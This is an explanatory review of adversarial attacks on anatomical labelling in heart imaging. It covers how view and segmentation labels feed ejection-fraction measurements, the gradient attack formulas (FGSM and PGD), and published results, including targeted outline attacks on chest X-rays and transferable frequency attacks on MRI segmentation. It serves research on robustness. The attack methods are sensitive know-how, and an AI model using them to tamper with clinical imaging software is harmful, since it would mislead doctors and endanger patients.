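# Adversarial attacks on anatomical labelling in medical imaging: from a mislabelled heart structure to a wrong clinical recommendation

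## How does a label on a heart scan reach a treatment decision?

In anatomical labelling, medical imaging software names what a scan shows. A label can apply to a whole image ("apical four-chamber view of the heart") or to each pixel ("left ventricle"). Heart-imaging software then measures the structure it has labelled, and doctors use the measurement to diagnose disease and choose treatment. In an adversarial attack, someone alters the scan, usually too slightly to see, to make the software mislabel it. The potential harm depends on how the labels are used and how often they are wrong without an attack.

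### The heart and the machines that image it

The heart has four chambers. The right atrium collects blood from the body and passes it to the right ventricle, which pumps it to the lungs. The left atrium collects blood from the lungs and passes it to the left ventricle, the most muscular chamber, which pumps it to the rest of the body. Four valves keep the blood moving one way: the tricuspid valve between the right atrium and right ventricle, the mitral valve between the left atrium and left ventricle, and the pulmonary and aortic valves at the exits of the right and left ventricles. A valve can leak (regurgitation) or narrow (stenosis).

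Ultrasound of the heart, or echocardiography, shows the chambers and valve leaflets moving in real time. Its Doppler mode measures the speed and direction of blood flow, which is how cardiologists usually find a leaking or narrowed valve. The images are grainy, ribs and lungs block part of the view, and the results depend heavily on the person holding the probe. MRI is slower but gives cleaner image slices, which work well for assessing chamber volumes and heart muscle but less well for thin, fast-moving leaflets. CT shows sharp three-dimensional anatomy, including the coronary arteries and the calcium on a diseased valve, but exposes the patient to X-rays. Ultrasound is the routine choice, and *EchoJEPA* (Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 30 million studies a year in the United States.

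### One echocardiogram, step by step

Suppose a patient arrives short of breath and a doctor orders an echocardiogram. A sonographer holds the probe against the chest at several positions and angles and records dozens of clips and stills. The machine saves them as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, and the hospital's picture archive (PACS) stores and distributes them. Software then begins to analyse the images.

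The process begins with view classification, deciding which standard view each ultrasound clip shows. The apical four-chamber view shows all four chambers from the tip of the heart. Rotating the probe gives the apical two-chamber view, which shows only the left atrium and left ventricle. Skoczylas, Deleska and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Echocardiographic Workflow*, explain that classification comes first because the software has to tell the views apart before it can apply the right measurement rules to each. Jura (2026), in *QuantumBoostNet*, calls it the "routing step". Later steps use the view label without checking it, so a program that outlines the left ventricle in four-chamber clips will produce some outline for any clip it receives.

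The system next selects two frames, one when the ventricle is fullest (end-diastole) and one when it is emptiest (end-systole), using the patient's ECG trace or the images themselves. The outlining step then uses these frames without checking that they are the right ones. If the end-systolic frame is slightly late, the ventricle will have already begun to refill, and the heart will look weaker than it is.

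Many systems also have a quality gate that rejects clips too poor to measure. Skoczylas and colleagues remark that a measurement from a bad image can be worse than none. The system then treats any clip that passes the gate as usable.

The software then segments the image, labelling every pixel with a structure. The public ACDC dataset of MRI scans uses a simple scheme. Its *Evaluation procedure* assigns 0 to the background, 1 to the cavity of the right ventricle, 2 to the heart muscle and 3 to the cavity of the left ventricle. An experienced user traced the left ventricle's borders, a cardiologist with 10 years' experience corrected the contours, and a cardiologist from another hospital, with 20 years' experience, checked them. Where the two cardiologists disagreed, they reached a consensus. Some of the reference labels follow conventions, such as counting the small muscles that protrude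 into the left ventricle as part of its cavity and excluding the outflow portion of the right ventricle from the right ventricle's cavity.

The measurement step turns outlines into numbers. The best-known measurement is the ejection fraction (EF), the share of the blood in the left ventricle that one beat pumps out. The standard ultrasound method needs outlines from two different apical views, so it depends on both the view labels and the outlines. In *Artificial intelligence automation of echocardiographic measurements*, Sahashi, Ieki and colleagues (2025) built an open system that classifies views, segments images and produces 18 measurements, from wall thickness to the speed of blood through the aortic valve.

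The measurements then go into a report. According to the review *AI in Echocardiography*, the commercial system from US2.ai takes measurements automatically and drafts a report that marks findings as normal or abnormal by guideline criteria. At this stage the software compares the measurements with cut-offs but does not check whether they are correct.

The last software step is clinical decision support, which turns patient data, including image measurements, into alerts, diagnoses or treatment suggestions. For example, an EF of 40% or below is the usual criterion for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, a diagnosis with its own set of drugs. Software can apply this rule using only the number, and a doctor who sees "38%" can't tell from it whether the outline used to calculate it followed the ventricle or included part of the atrium.

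*EchoAgent* (2026) works this way, with one model identifying the views, another outlining the structures, and the measurements coming after. But a growing group of models estimates EF straight from the video, and *The segmentation ceiling* (2026) found that giving such a model explicit outlines of the ventricle did not improve its estimates. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* points out that when a model predicts a failing ventricle directly from pixels, the clinician has no contour to check the prediction against. An attacker would not need to corrupt a structure label in such a system, because it estimates EF without one.

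### View labels, structure labels and disease labels

One product can use all three kinds of label. *Point-of-care echocardiography screening for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy using automated deep-learning analysis* describes a commercial system that detects a disease in which the heart muscle thickens. The system labels the view of each clip, outlines the walls of the left ventricle and measures their thickness. A separate network checks for the disease's visual pattern, and the system combines the results into a probability that the patient has the disease.

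A doctor who reads a wrong disease label, such as "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy", can check it against the images, the symptoms and the family history. A wrong view or structure label introduces the error earlier, so the doctor sees a wrong measurement that looks ordinary.

A view error tends to affect the whole analysis, because the software applies the rules for one view to an image of another. *Robust fine-grained echocardiographic view classification with supervised contrastive learning* (Naidoo, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixing up the apical two-, three- and four-chamber views corrupts both EF and strain (a measure of how much the heart muscle shortens), because the planes are not interchangeable. A view error can also exclude evidence from the analysis. The system in *Automated Deep Learning Phenotyping of Tricuspid Regurgitation in Echocardiography* (Vrudhula, Vukadinovic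 and colleagues, 2025) first selects the four-chamber clips with colour Doppler over the tricuspid valve and then checks only those for a leak, so any clip missed in the first stage is never checked.

A few stray pixels at the edge of the ventricle barely change its measured volume, but a slab of atrium counted as ventricle can change it a lot. Whether that changes the diagnosis depends on how close the patient's measurement was to a cut-off. *CineMR* (2026), a system for heart MRI that classifies patients from such measurements, lists among its limitations that segmentation errors can carry through to the final category.

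### How often the labels are wrong without an attacker

View classification looked nearly solved early on. In *Fast and accurate view classification of echocardiograms using deep learning*, Madani, Arnaout and colleagues (2018) reported 97.8% accuracy on video clips of 12 views. Their network scored 91.7% on single low-resolution stills of 15 views, while four board-certified echocardiographers averaged 79.4% on a subset of the same stills. Most of the errors were between adjacent views, such as the apical two-chamber and three-chamber views, which a sonographer can switch between with a slight turn of the wrist.

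A full examination can include many more than fifteen views. Naidoo and colleagues sorted 91,139 images from a London hospital trust into the 47 views that a full examination there includes, and published the test images as a dataset, TTE47. One cardiologist labelled all the images, and two more experts then labelled the 5,447 test images without seeing anyone else's labels.

All three experts agreed on 3,327 images, two of the three agreed on 1,567, and all three differed on 553, so 38.9% of the images had no unanimous label. (Naidoo and colleagues give 28.8% as the figure that includes partial disagreement, but by their own counts it covers only the images on which two of the three agreed.) Some of this disagreement may be abstention, since two of the experts could answer "not sure" and the first could not. The pairs of experts scored 0.72, 0.76 and 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects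 agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

I would not read this as experts failing to recognise the heart.

Much of the disagreement was about framing, such as whether a two-chamber picture is the full view or a close-up of the atrium, or which of several near-identical long-axis and short-axis variants an image shows. The accuracy of the network that Naidoo and colleagues trained is consistent with this, rising from 94.2% on all 47 views to 97.0% after they merged the variants into 20 categories, and to 98.8% on seven broad families. The errors that matter most for EF, in which one apical plane is mistaken for another, are among those no longer counted when the 20 categories are reduced to seven. Newer systems still make these errors. The two- and four-chamber views are among the pairs that the view classifier in *EchoSonar-R* (2026) confuses most often.

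The 94.2% score partly reflects one cardiologist's labelling habits. The cardiologist who labelled the training images also provided the reference labels used for scoring, and the network's kappa was 0.95 with that cardiologist but 0.76 and 0.71 with the other two experts.

Structure labels are usually scored with Dice or IoU (intersection over union), which both measure how well a predicted region overlaps a reference region, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Dice gives the higher score when the regions partly overlap. For example, a Dice score of 0.92 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.85.

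EchoNet-Dynamic, the benchmark for most later work, has a Dice score of 0.92. Researchers at Stanford released it in 2020 with 10,030 four-chamber videos. It outlines the left ventricle in every frame, but a separate network estimates EF from the video. The outlines serve mainly to find each heartbeat and to give a human something to check. Its EF estimates differed from the human readings by 4.1 percentage points on average, and by 6.0 points at a second hospital.

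EchoNet-Dynamic has since been superseded, mostly by foundation models such as EchoCLIP, PanEcho, EchoPrime, EchoFM and EchoJEPA, which learn from very large video collections and then serve many tasks. Whether they read EF better is less clear than their launch papers suggest. Munim and colleagues report an average error of 4.26 points for their own EchoJEPA against 5.33 for EchoPrime, on their own hospital's data. *EchoAlign* (2026) compares models on the Stanford videos using root mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily. There, the same two models are nearly equal, at 6.49 and 6.57 points, and four others do somewhat worse. EchoNet-Dynamic's own figure was lower, at 5.3, although the test protocols may differ and it had the advantage of training on videos from the same hospital.

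*EchoRisk* (2026) treats an EF error within 5 points as clinically acceptable and warns that one beyond 10 may change treatment near a cut-off. Even when the average error is 4 or 5 points, many individual errors can exceed 5. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) tested its model, SonoBase, on 100 patients. The model outlined the ventricle after being prompted with a box around it, and software computed EF from the outlines. The average error was 6.63 points without any attack, and 16 of the 100 patients were placed on the wrong side of the 40% cut-off.

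An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between measurements. Sahashi and colleagues report an overall R² of 0.967, where 1 means perfect prediction, but individual measurements range from 0.27 for the width of the ascending aorta to 0.94 for the movement of the tricuspid valve's ring. The overall figure is higher than any individual one because it pools quantities of very different sizes. A model can raise its pooled score just by predicting larger numbers for blood speeds in centimetres per second than for wall thicknesses in centimetres. When two cardiologists reviewed 180 of the largest disagreements between the model and the sonographers, they preferred the sonographer in 91 cases and the model in 20. They found both acceptable in 54, and the image was too poor to measure in the remaining 15.

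Any attack has to be judged against the ordinary error in measuring ejection fraction (EF). An attacker who shifts EF by 3 points does little that this error does not already do, but ordinary error does not let anyone shift EF by 15 points in a chosen direction for a chosen patient.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. Its value is hard to interpret without the intensity scale, because a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is the same as about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3% of the full range.

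A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong output, such as "two-chamber view" for a four-chamber clip, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong output. The attacker knows the model's weights, the numbers set by training, in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. A transfer attack is a black-box attack computed on a substitute model and then applied to the real one. Substitutes are easy to find in this field because Sahashi and colleagues, like the developers of several other research models, have put their code and weights online.

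## How can a barely visible change make a network name the wrong structure?

A neural network uses pixel values to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. Because each score depends on so many pixels, tiny changes across all of them can together lower one score and raise another, even though no single pixel changes enough to see. Attackers find these changes with the same calculus that developers use to train the network.

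### From training to attack

During training, developers measure a network's mistakes with a loss, a number that is small when the correct label gets a high score and large when it does not. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Then they change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

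An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Brightening a pixel with a positive gradient would raise the loss, as would darkening one with a negative gradient. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so the calculation takes little compute.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

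x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered image, y the correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" reduces each value in it to +1 or −1. Each pixel therefore becomes brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss, by exactly ε, the perturbation budget. In the best-known example, a change the size of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image made the network GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph.

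FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how much PGD misses by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. A much stronger attack could still exist, but an attacker using gradients would probably not find it. Medical-imaging research still builds on both methods. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes newer variants that carry momentum from one step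 to the next, which makes the altered image more likely to fool other networks too.

Both formulas are untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the chosen wrong label, ỹ, in place of y and changes the plus sign to a minus:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, ỹ))]

Each step now lowers the loss for, say, "right ventricle", moving the image towards that label. The sign of the step is easy to get wrong. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, print a PGD formula that uses a plus sign with the target label, which would push the image away from its target. This is probably a misprint, because they ran their attacks with a standard software library.

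### A toy classifier

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a scan has 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in all), each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The classifier answers "left ventricle" if the total is above zero and "right ventricle" if it is below. For this scan, the total is 0.4.

The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001. Over 50,176 pixels that adds up to about 0.50, so the score falls from 0.40 to about −0.10 and the label flips. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels out of 255, which would be hard to notice in a grainy ultrasound image. Even 0.008 would have been just enough. (On a real scan the effect would be somewhat weaker,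 since black pixels can't get any darker.)

If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, each still moves the score by 0.00001, but about half raise it and half lower it, so the changes nearly cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, here 224, so the score moves by about 224 × 0.00001, or 0.002. For random noise to erase a lead of 0.4, each pixel would typically have to change by about 1.8, which is more than the full range from black to white.

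Goodfellow and colleagues give a general rule for an image with n pixels and weights of average size m. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. Their attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but it used an ε of 0.25, a change that is easy to see. Those images have only 784 pixels, so each pixel had to contribute more.

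The factor of 224 also applies to more complicated classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundary between two labels is flat enough, random noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to change the label, where d is the number of pixels. Their predictions closely matched measurements on deep networks.

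Researchers disagree about whether deep networks are vulnerable because they behave like the toy classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly how networks respond along straight lines through the space of images, and found more bends in the FGSM direction than in random directions. It concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. This is a serious problem for the claim that networks are linear along the path of an attack, but a much smaller one for the arithmetic. The argument by Fawzi and colleagues requires only a nearly flat boundary between labels. The bends may also partly explain why PGD, which keeps correcting its direction, is stronger than FGSM.

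### Outlines, volumes and video

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so its loss combines the errors across the image. The attacker's target is therefore a whole mask, a map of the labels the attacker wants. Early attacks tried to make every pixel wrong, which produced shapes that no doctor would believe. *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) introduced the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack, which took its target mask from another image in the same dataset so that the false outline would look real.

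The basic version of Ozbulak and colleagues' attack took its gradient from every pixel at each step, including the many that already had the target label and needed no further change. Across 1,000 attempts, the network's outline overlapped the target with an average IoU of only 47% on images of the optic disc in the eye and 43% on skin lesions. When the attack took its gradient only from pixels that did not yet have the target label, these figures rose to 94% and 89%. Adjusting the step size as the overlap grew raised the optic disc figure to 97%. Ozbulak and colleagues call the changes mostly invisible, and the average change was tiny, but the most heavily altered pixel typically changed by about 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 40 grey levels.

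*Adversarial Heart Attack* (Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues, 2021) later got similar control with ordinary PGD and a much tighter limit. It altered the outlines a network drew on chest X-rays, including the heart's, while changing no pixel by more than 2% of the intensity range. In that network, each pixel's label depends on a 184 × 184 pixel patch around it, about a third as wide as the image. The attack on the heart still worked when the researchers confined the noise to the area that could influence the heart's labels. Confining it to a tight box around the heart disrupted the attack, so the attacker needs to alter the surrounding part of the image as well.

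Changing one label can also change others. When Bortsova and colleagues targeted only the heart, the outlines of other structures became less accurate, so they had to include the correct outlines of those structures in the target. When they shrank the collarbone, the lung label often filled the space around it, even though that space was background in the target. FGSM failed to make these targeted changes, but PGD succeeded with 100 steps. This is probably because each pixel influences thousands of labels, and once some of them have switched, the best change for the rest is different.

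CT and MRI add a third dimension, and ultrasound adds time. If software labels an MRI scan slice by slice, an attack on one slice could produce a ventricle that narrows abruptly and then widens again. A false outline in one frame of an ultrasound clip would make the ventricle appear to jump. To look plausible, the labels have to change together across neighbouring slices or frames, which limits the attacker. But a network that takes in a whole clip also gives the attacker more pixels to change. A clip of 32 frames at the toy example's resolution has 1.6 million pixels. If the weights stayed the same size, an aligned change would move the score 32 times as far, and random noise less than six times as far. Real weights would not stay the same size, so only experiments on clips and volumes can show whether the extra pixels help the attacker more than the need for consistent labels hinders them.

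An attacker can also alter an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry gradual shading to fine ones that carry edges and speckle. Strengthening or weakening one wave changes nearly every pixel slightly, and the gradient method works on wave strengths just as it does on pixels. Fine patterns are hard to see in a grainy image, but smoothing or compression can remove them. Broad patterns survive better and may look like uneven brightness. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a test of neural networks that compress ordinary images, found that the versions that keep mainly coarse structure partly suppress adversarial changes. Limiting an attack to a few frequencies may increase the size of the change it needs by less than expected. According to Fawzi and colleagues' analysis, an attack confined to a random 1% of the possible directions needs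 a change only about ten times as large as the smallest unrestricted one, though this is a rough guide because frequency bands are not random directions.

### Why medical networks may be easier to fool

The claim that medical networks are unusually fragile comes largely from Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They attacked networks that diagnosed disease from photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. PGD with a budget of 1/255 cut the networks' accuracy, which had been 88% to 94%, to below 1% on all three image types. They say attacks on ordinary photographs often need a budget of more than 8/255.

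That comparison is weaker than it looks because the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks, which have to reach one particular label among many, while Ma and colleagues' attacks were untargeted and mostly had only two labels to switch between. With a maximum change of 0.3/255 per pixel, PGD still cut accuracy on chest X-rays from 94% to 0.6%, but a change that small disappears when software saves the image in 8 bits, because each pixel rounds back to its original grey level. It could survive in a 12-bit X-ray file.

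Konz and Mazurowski (2024) made a fairer comparison in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They trained the same six networks on two-label tasks from seven radiology datasets and four sets of ordinary images, with equal numbers of training examples. The medical networks were still easier to attack. They attribute this to "label sharpness", a measure of how alike two images can be and still have different labels. A small tumour can be the only difference between a healthy breast scan and a cancerous one, whereas pictures of a cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere. They estimate label sharpness by dividing the difference between two images' labels by the distance between the images, and taking the largest value over many pairs. It was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical sets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the others.

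This could well apply to adjacent heart views, such as the apical two- and three-chamber views. But the evidence is correlational, and none of the seven medical tasks involved ultrasound or labelling an image pixel by pixel.

Another explanation is that networks rely on patterns that people don't use. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, using five sets of small medical images, including CT slices labelled by organ. For each training image, they picked a wrong label at random and used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to alter the image so that a trained network gave that label. The network might label a kidney slice "liver", for example, while any radiologist would still see a kidney. They then trained a new network on only the altered images and their wrong labels, and tested it on unaltered images with the correct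 labels.

If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than guessing. It beat chance on all five sets, scoring 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the label, even though people can't interpret them. Mouton and colleagues call these patterns nonrobust features, because a tiny change can make them indicate a different label.

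The patterns also make networks more accurate on ordinary test images, so developers have a reason to keep them. When Mouton and colleagues trained networks to resist adversarial changes, which discourages reliance on such patterns, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because the experiment manipulated the supposed cause. But it doesn't explain why medical networks would be more fragile than others, since earlier research found the same kind of patterns in ordinary photographs. Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 × 32 pixels. They expect similar results at higher resolution and in three dimensions, but did not test either, or segmentation.

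*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) makes a different argument, that medical images are highly standardised.

 

Hospitals take images in fixed positions with fixed settings, so an attack does not have to work across changes in angle or lighting, as one on a self-driving car's camera would. This makes the attacker's job easier but does not make the network more fragile. An attack on a stored file would not have to work across such changes even if hospitals varied their positions and settings.

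The same paper points out that medical developers often reuse a few popular network designs, which could make transfer attacks easier. But in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, a shared design was not enough for a precise attack. Their substitute network had the same design as the real one and shared 77 of its 100 training images, yet the targeted redrawing failed completely when they transferred it.

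Ma and colleagues attributed this vulnerability mainly to oversized networks. Developers often take a network designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories and use it to answer a yes-or-no question about a scan. Ma and colleagues found that the loss rose much more steeply around medical images than around photographs, and they argued that the networks' spare capacity was the cause. But they did not vary the size of the network to test this.

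Rodriguez and colleagues compared a plain five-layer network with four ResNets, a common family of deeper networks, of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. On unaltered chest X-rays, all five scored between 96% and 98%. Under a PGD attack, the five-layer network scored 88%, while the 8-layer ResNet scored 15% and the 50-layer one 0.8%. The researchers recommend choosing the smallest network that performs well enough.

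The results support that advice less clearly than the chest X-ray figures suggest. Among the ResNets, adding layers did not consistently lower the score under attack. On skin images the 20-layer version scored 38% and the 50-layer version 44%, and on retinal scans they were almost level, at 35% and 36%. The big gap is between the five-layer network and the ResNets, which differ in design as well as depth. Although the five-layer network is shallow, it has about 8.5 million weights, going by its published layer sizes, and an 8-layer ResNet can have far fewer.

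Research on other kinds of images is just as divided:

| Source | What it found about size |
|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Networks need more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images |
| *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) | Larger networks resisted attacks better, though earlier studies contradict one another |
| *Complexity Matters* (2024) | Larger networks tended to be more robust within one family, with little correlation across families |
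| *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) | Larger networks failed less often, but the average covers masks, random changes and shifts in image type, not PGD |
| *NIC-RobustBench* | Larger image-compression networks were easier to attack |

Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how fragile a network is. Training may explain part of the disagreement, because extra capacity can help a network resist attacks if developers train it to do so. In Rodriguez and colleagues' own tests on retinal scans, the 50-layer ResNet became the most robust of the four networks after such training.

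### Noise, poisoned data and fabricated scans

Ordinary noise can also cause wrong labels. The accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' standard network for retinal scans fell from 83% to 28% when they blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the images. But such noise isn't designed to produce a particular label, and it usually has to be far stronger than an adversarial change to do the same damage. Training on random noise doesn't protect a network against an attack either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack, FGSM, and the networks still mislabelled between 86% and 90% of the attacked images.

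In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the images or labels used to train the network. In the formulas above, poisoning changes the weights θ, while an adversarial example changes only the image x. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which makes the network behave normally unless an image contains a particular trigger. A hospital that received a poisoned network could get wrong labels for scans that nobody had altered.

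A fabricated or swapped scan can mislead even when the software labels it correctly, because the left ventricle it shows belongs to another patient or to nobody. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* notes that software could catch a swapped scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier images, since anatomy differs from person to person. That check would not catch an adversarial change, which leaves the patient's own anatomy in place.

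Some attacks warp the anatomy in an image as well as changing the brightness of its pixels. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (2019) describes one that lowers the Dice score by an amount the attacker sets in advance. The altered image still comes from the patient's own scan, but a limit on how far each pixel may change is a poor measure of how far the anatomy has moved.

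## Has anyone made a network mislabel the heart?

Yes, researchers have made networks mislabel the heart on chest X-rays, MRI scans and ultrasound images, though mostly with full access to the network's weights. Only one of these experiments had the attacker also choose the shape of the false outline. It used chest X-rays, which show the heart as a single shadow without its chambers. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the software that identifies which view a heart ultrasound clip shows.

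### A heart symbol on a chest X-ray

Earlier attacks on medical outlines had aimed for false shapes that looked plausible, but Bortsova and colleagues aimed for a heart symbol like the one on a playing card. That symbol would not have appeared in any network's training data, so the experiment tested whether the anatomy a network has learned limits the shapes an attacker can make it produce.

They used a public Japanese collection of 247 chest X-rays. Other researchers had traced the heart, lungs and collarbones in some of the images. They trained a slimmed-down U-Net, a standard design for outlining structures in medical images, on 100 X-rays and attacked it on 20 others. For each of the 20, they centred the symbol on the real heart, once small and once large, and ran 100 steps of PGD. They also tested the attack as a transfer attack. The table gives the average IoU, in per cent, between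 the network's outline of the heart and the symbol.

| Largest change to any pixel (share of intensity range) | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small symbol, weights known | 88.0 | 96.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Large symbol, weights known | 66.7 | 83.2 | 95.2 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Small symbol, transfer attack | 34.3 | 35.3 | 36.8 | 41.2 | 28.9 |
| Large symbol, transfer attack | 43.3 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 38.9 | 13.1 |

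A 2% change, about five grey levels out of 255, was enough to make the network's outline overlap the attacker's small symbol by 97.8%. This was a closer match than the network achieved for the heart on unaltered X-rays, where its outline overlapped the human tracing by 87.3%. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that the network had never really learned the heart's shape.

A correct outline of the heart would overlap the small symbol by about 34%, because the symbol sits on top of the heart, so the 34% in the third row isn't evidence that the attack partly worked. With changes of up to 2%, the transfer attack barely affected the outlines, which still overlapped the human tracings by 84% to 86%. At 8%, that overlap fell to 22% for the small symbol and 26% for the large one, and the overlap with the symbol fell too. The 8% change ruined the outlines but didn't let the attacker control what replaced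 them.

Bortsova and colleagues infer that the risk of someone manipulating an outline is limited when the network's weights are secret. Their evidence for this is weak because it comes from one pair of networks and one attack method. They didn't try any of the methods designed to transfer between networks, which they acknowledge might do better.

A heart drawn somewhat too large is more worrying than a heart symbol. The symbol would give the attack away, but an enlarged heart is a common finding on a chest X-ray. With the change capped at 2%, the researchers tried to make the network draw outlines between 0.4 and 1.8 times the real size. For the heart, the network's outline overlapped the false one by 95% to 99% at every size they tried. The overlap was highest at 1.2 times the real size, where the false outline is also easiest to believe.

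The attack worked less well on the lungs. At 1.8 times the real size, the overlap was 78% for the left lung and 83% for the right, because the lung label often did not spread into the air at the corners of the picture, the area around the neck or the gap between the lungs. Some of the larger false hearts also did not spread as far over the lungs as they should have. The collarbones fell in between, at 88% to 99%. Bortsova and colleagues' explanation is that a label spreads more easily into areas that look like the organ.

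If the same holds inside the heart, the border between the left ventricle and the left atrium should be easy to move, because both chambers contain blood and look much alike on ultrasound and MRI. Pushing the ventricle's label out into the heart muscle should be harder. These are guesses based on chest X-rays, and nobody seems to have tried either attack on a scan that shows the chambers.

### The chambers on MRI

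In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) trained six networks to label the two ventricles and the heart muscle on the ACDC scans, then attacked them. U-Net and SegResNet are convolutional networks, which build up a label from small neighbourhoods of the image. UNETR and SwinUNETR use transformers, which compare distant parts of the image directly. The two versions of UMamba add a component that processes the image as a long sequence, keeping a running summary as it goes.

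The budget for FGSM and PGD was 8/255, and PGD took 20 steps. A fourth column gives the result of a frequency attack, which has no per-pixel limit. It discards information from the waves that make up the image, somewhat as lossy compression does. The scores after each attack are the original Dice scores minus the average losses reported by Malik and colleagues.

| Network | Dice, no attack | After FGSM | After PGD | After frequency attack |
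|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| SegResNet | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| UNETR | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| UMamba-B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| UMamba-E | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

PGD reduced every network's Dice score to between 0.20 and 0.25, while random noise lowered it by about 0.01 on average. The average drop from PGD was 0.62 on the heart scans, compared with between 0.39 and 0.48 on the benchmark's other three datasets, two of abdominal organs and one of head and neck tumours.

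The heart results don't support Malik and colleagues' main finding, that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks and that Mamba-based networks are the most vulnerable. UNETR's score fell the least under PGD, but it started lowest and ended no higher than the others. The two Mamba-based networks ended with the highest scores. When the attacker had the weights, the choice among these six designs made almost no difference on the heart. Even across all four datasets, the network with the largest average drop in score was SegResNet, which is convolutional.

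All these attacks were untargeted, meaning that they weren't designed to produce a particular error. A Dice score of 0.2 means that most of the labelling is wrong, but it doesn't show how, and a fragmented ventricle is a different problem from one that is smoothly 20% too large. The scores are also averages over structures. An average of 0.21 over three structures could mean that all three are badly wrong, or that one scores about 0.6 and the other two score close to zero. EF depends on the cavity of the left ventricle, so it matters whether that is the structure still labelled fairly well. All 150 ACDC scans also come from one medical centre.

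Malik and colleagues then computed attacks on each network and tested them on the other five. Scans altered with PGD lowered the other networks' Dice scores by only 0.02 to 0.06 on average. FGSM lowered them slightly more, by 0.04 to 0.08, although it is the weaker method against the network it was computed on. They attribute this to attacks with many steps fitting too closely to one network's quirks. This is consistent with the heart symbol's failure to transfer.

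The frequency attack did transfer to the other networks, lowering their scores by 0.23 to 0.28 on average. This is the best evidence so far that an attacker without access to a network's weights can corrupt its labels on a heart scan.

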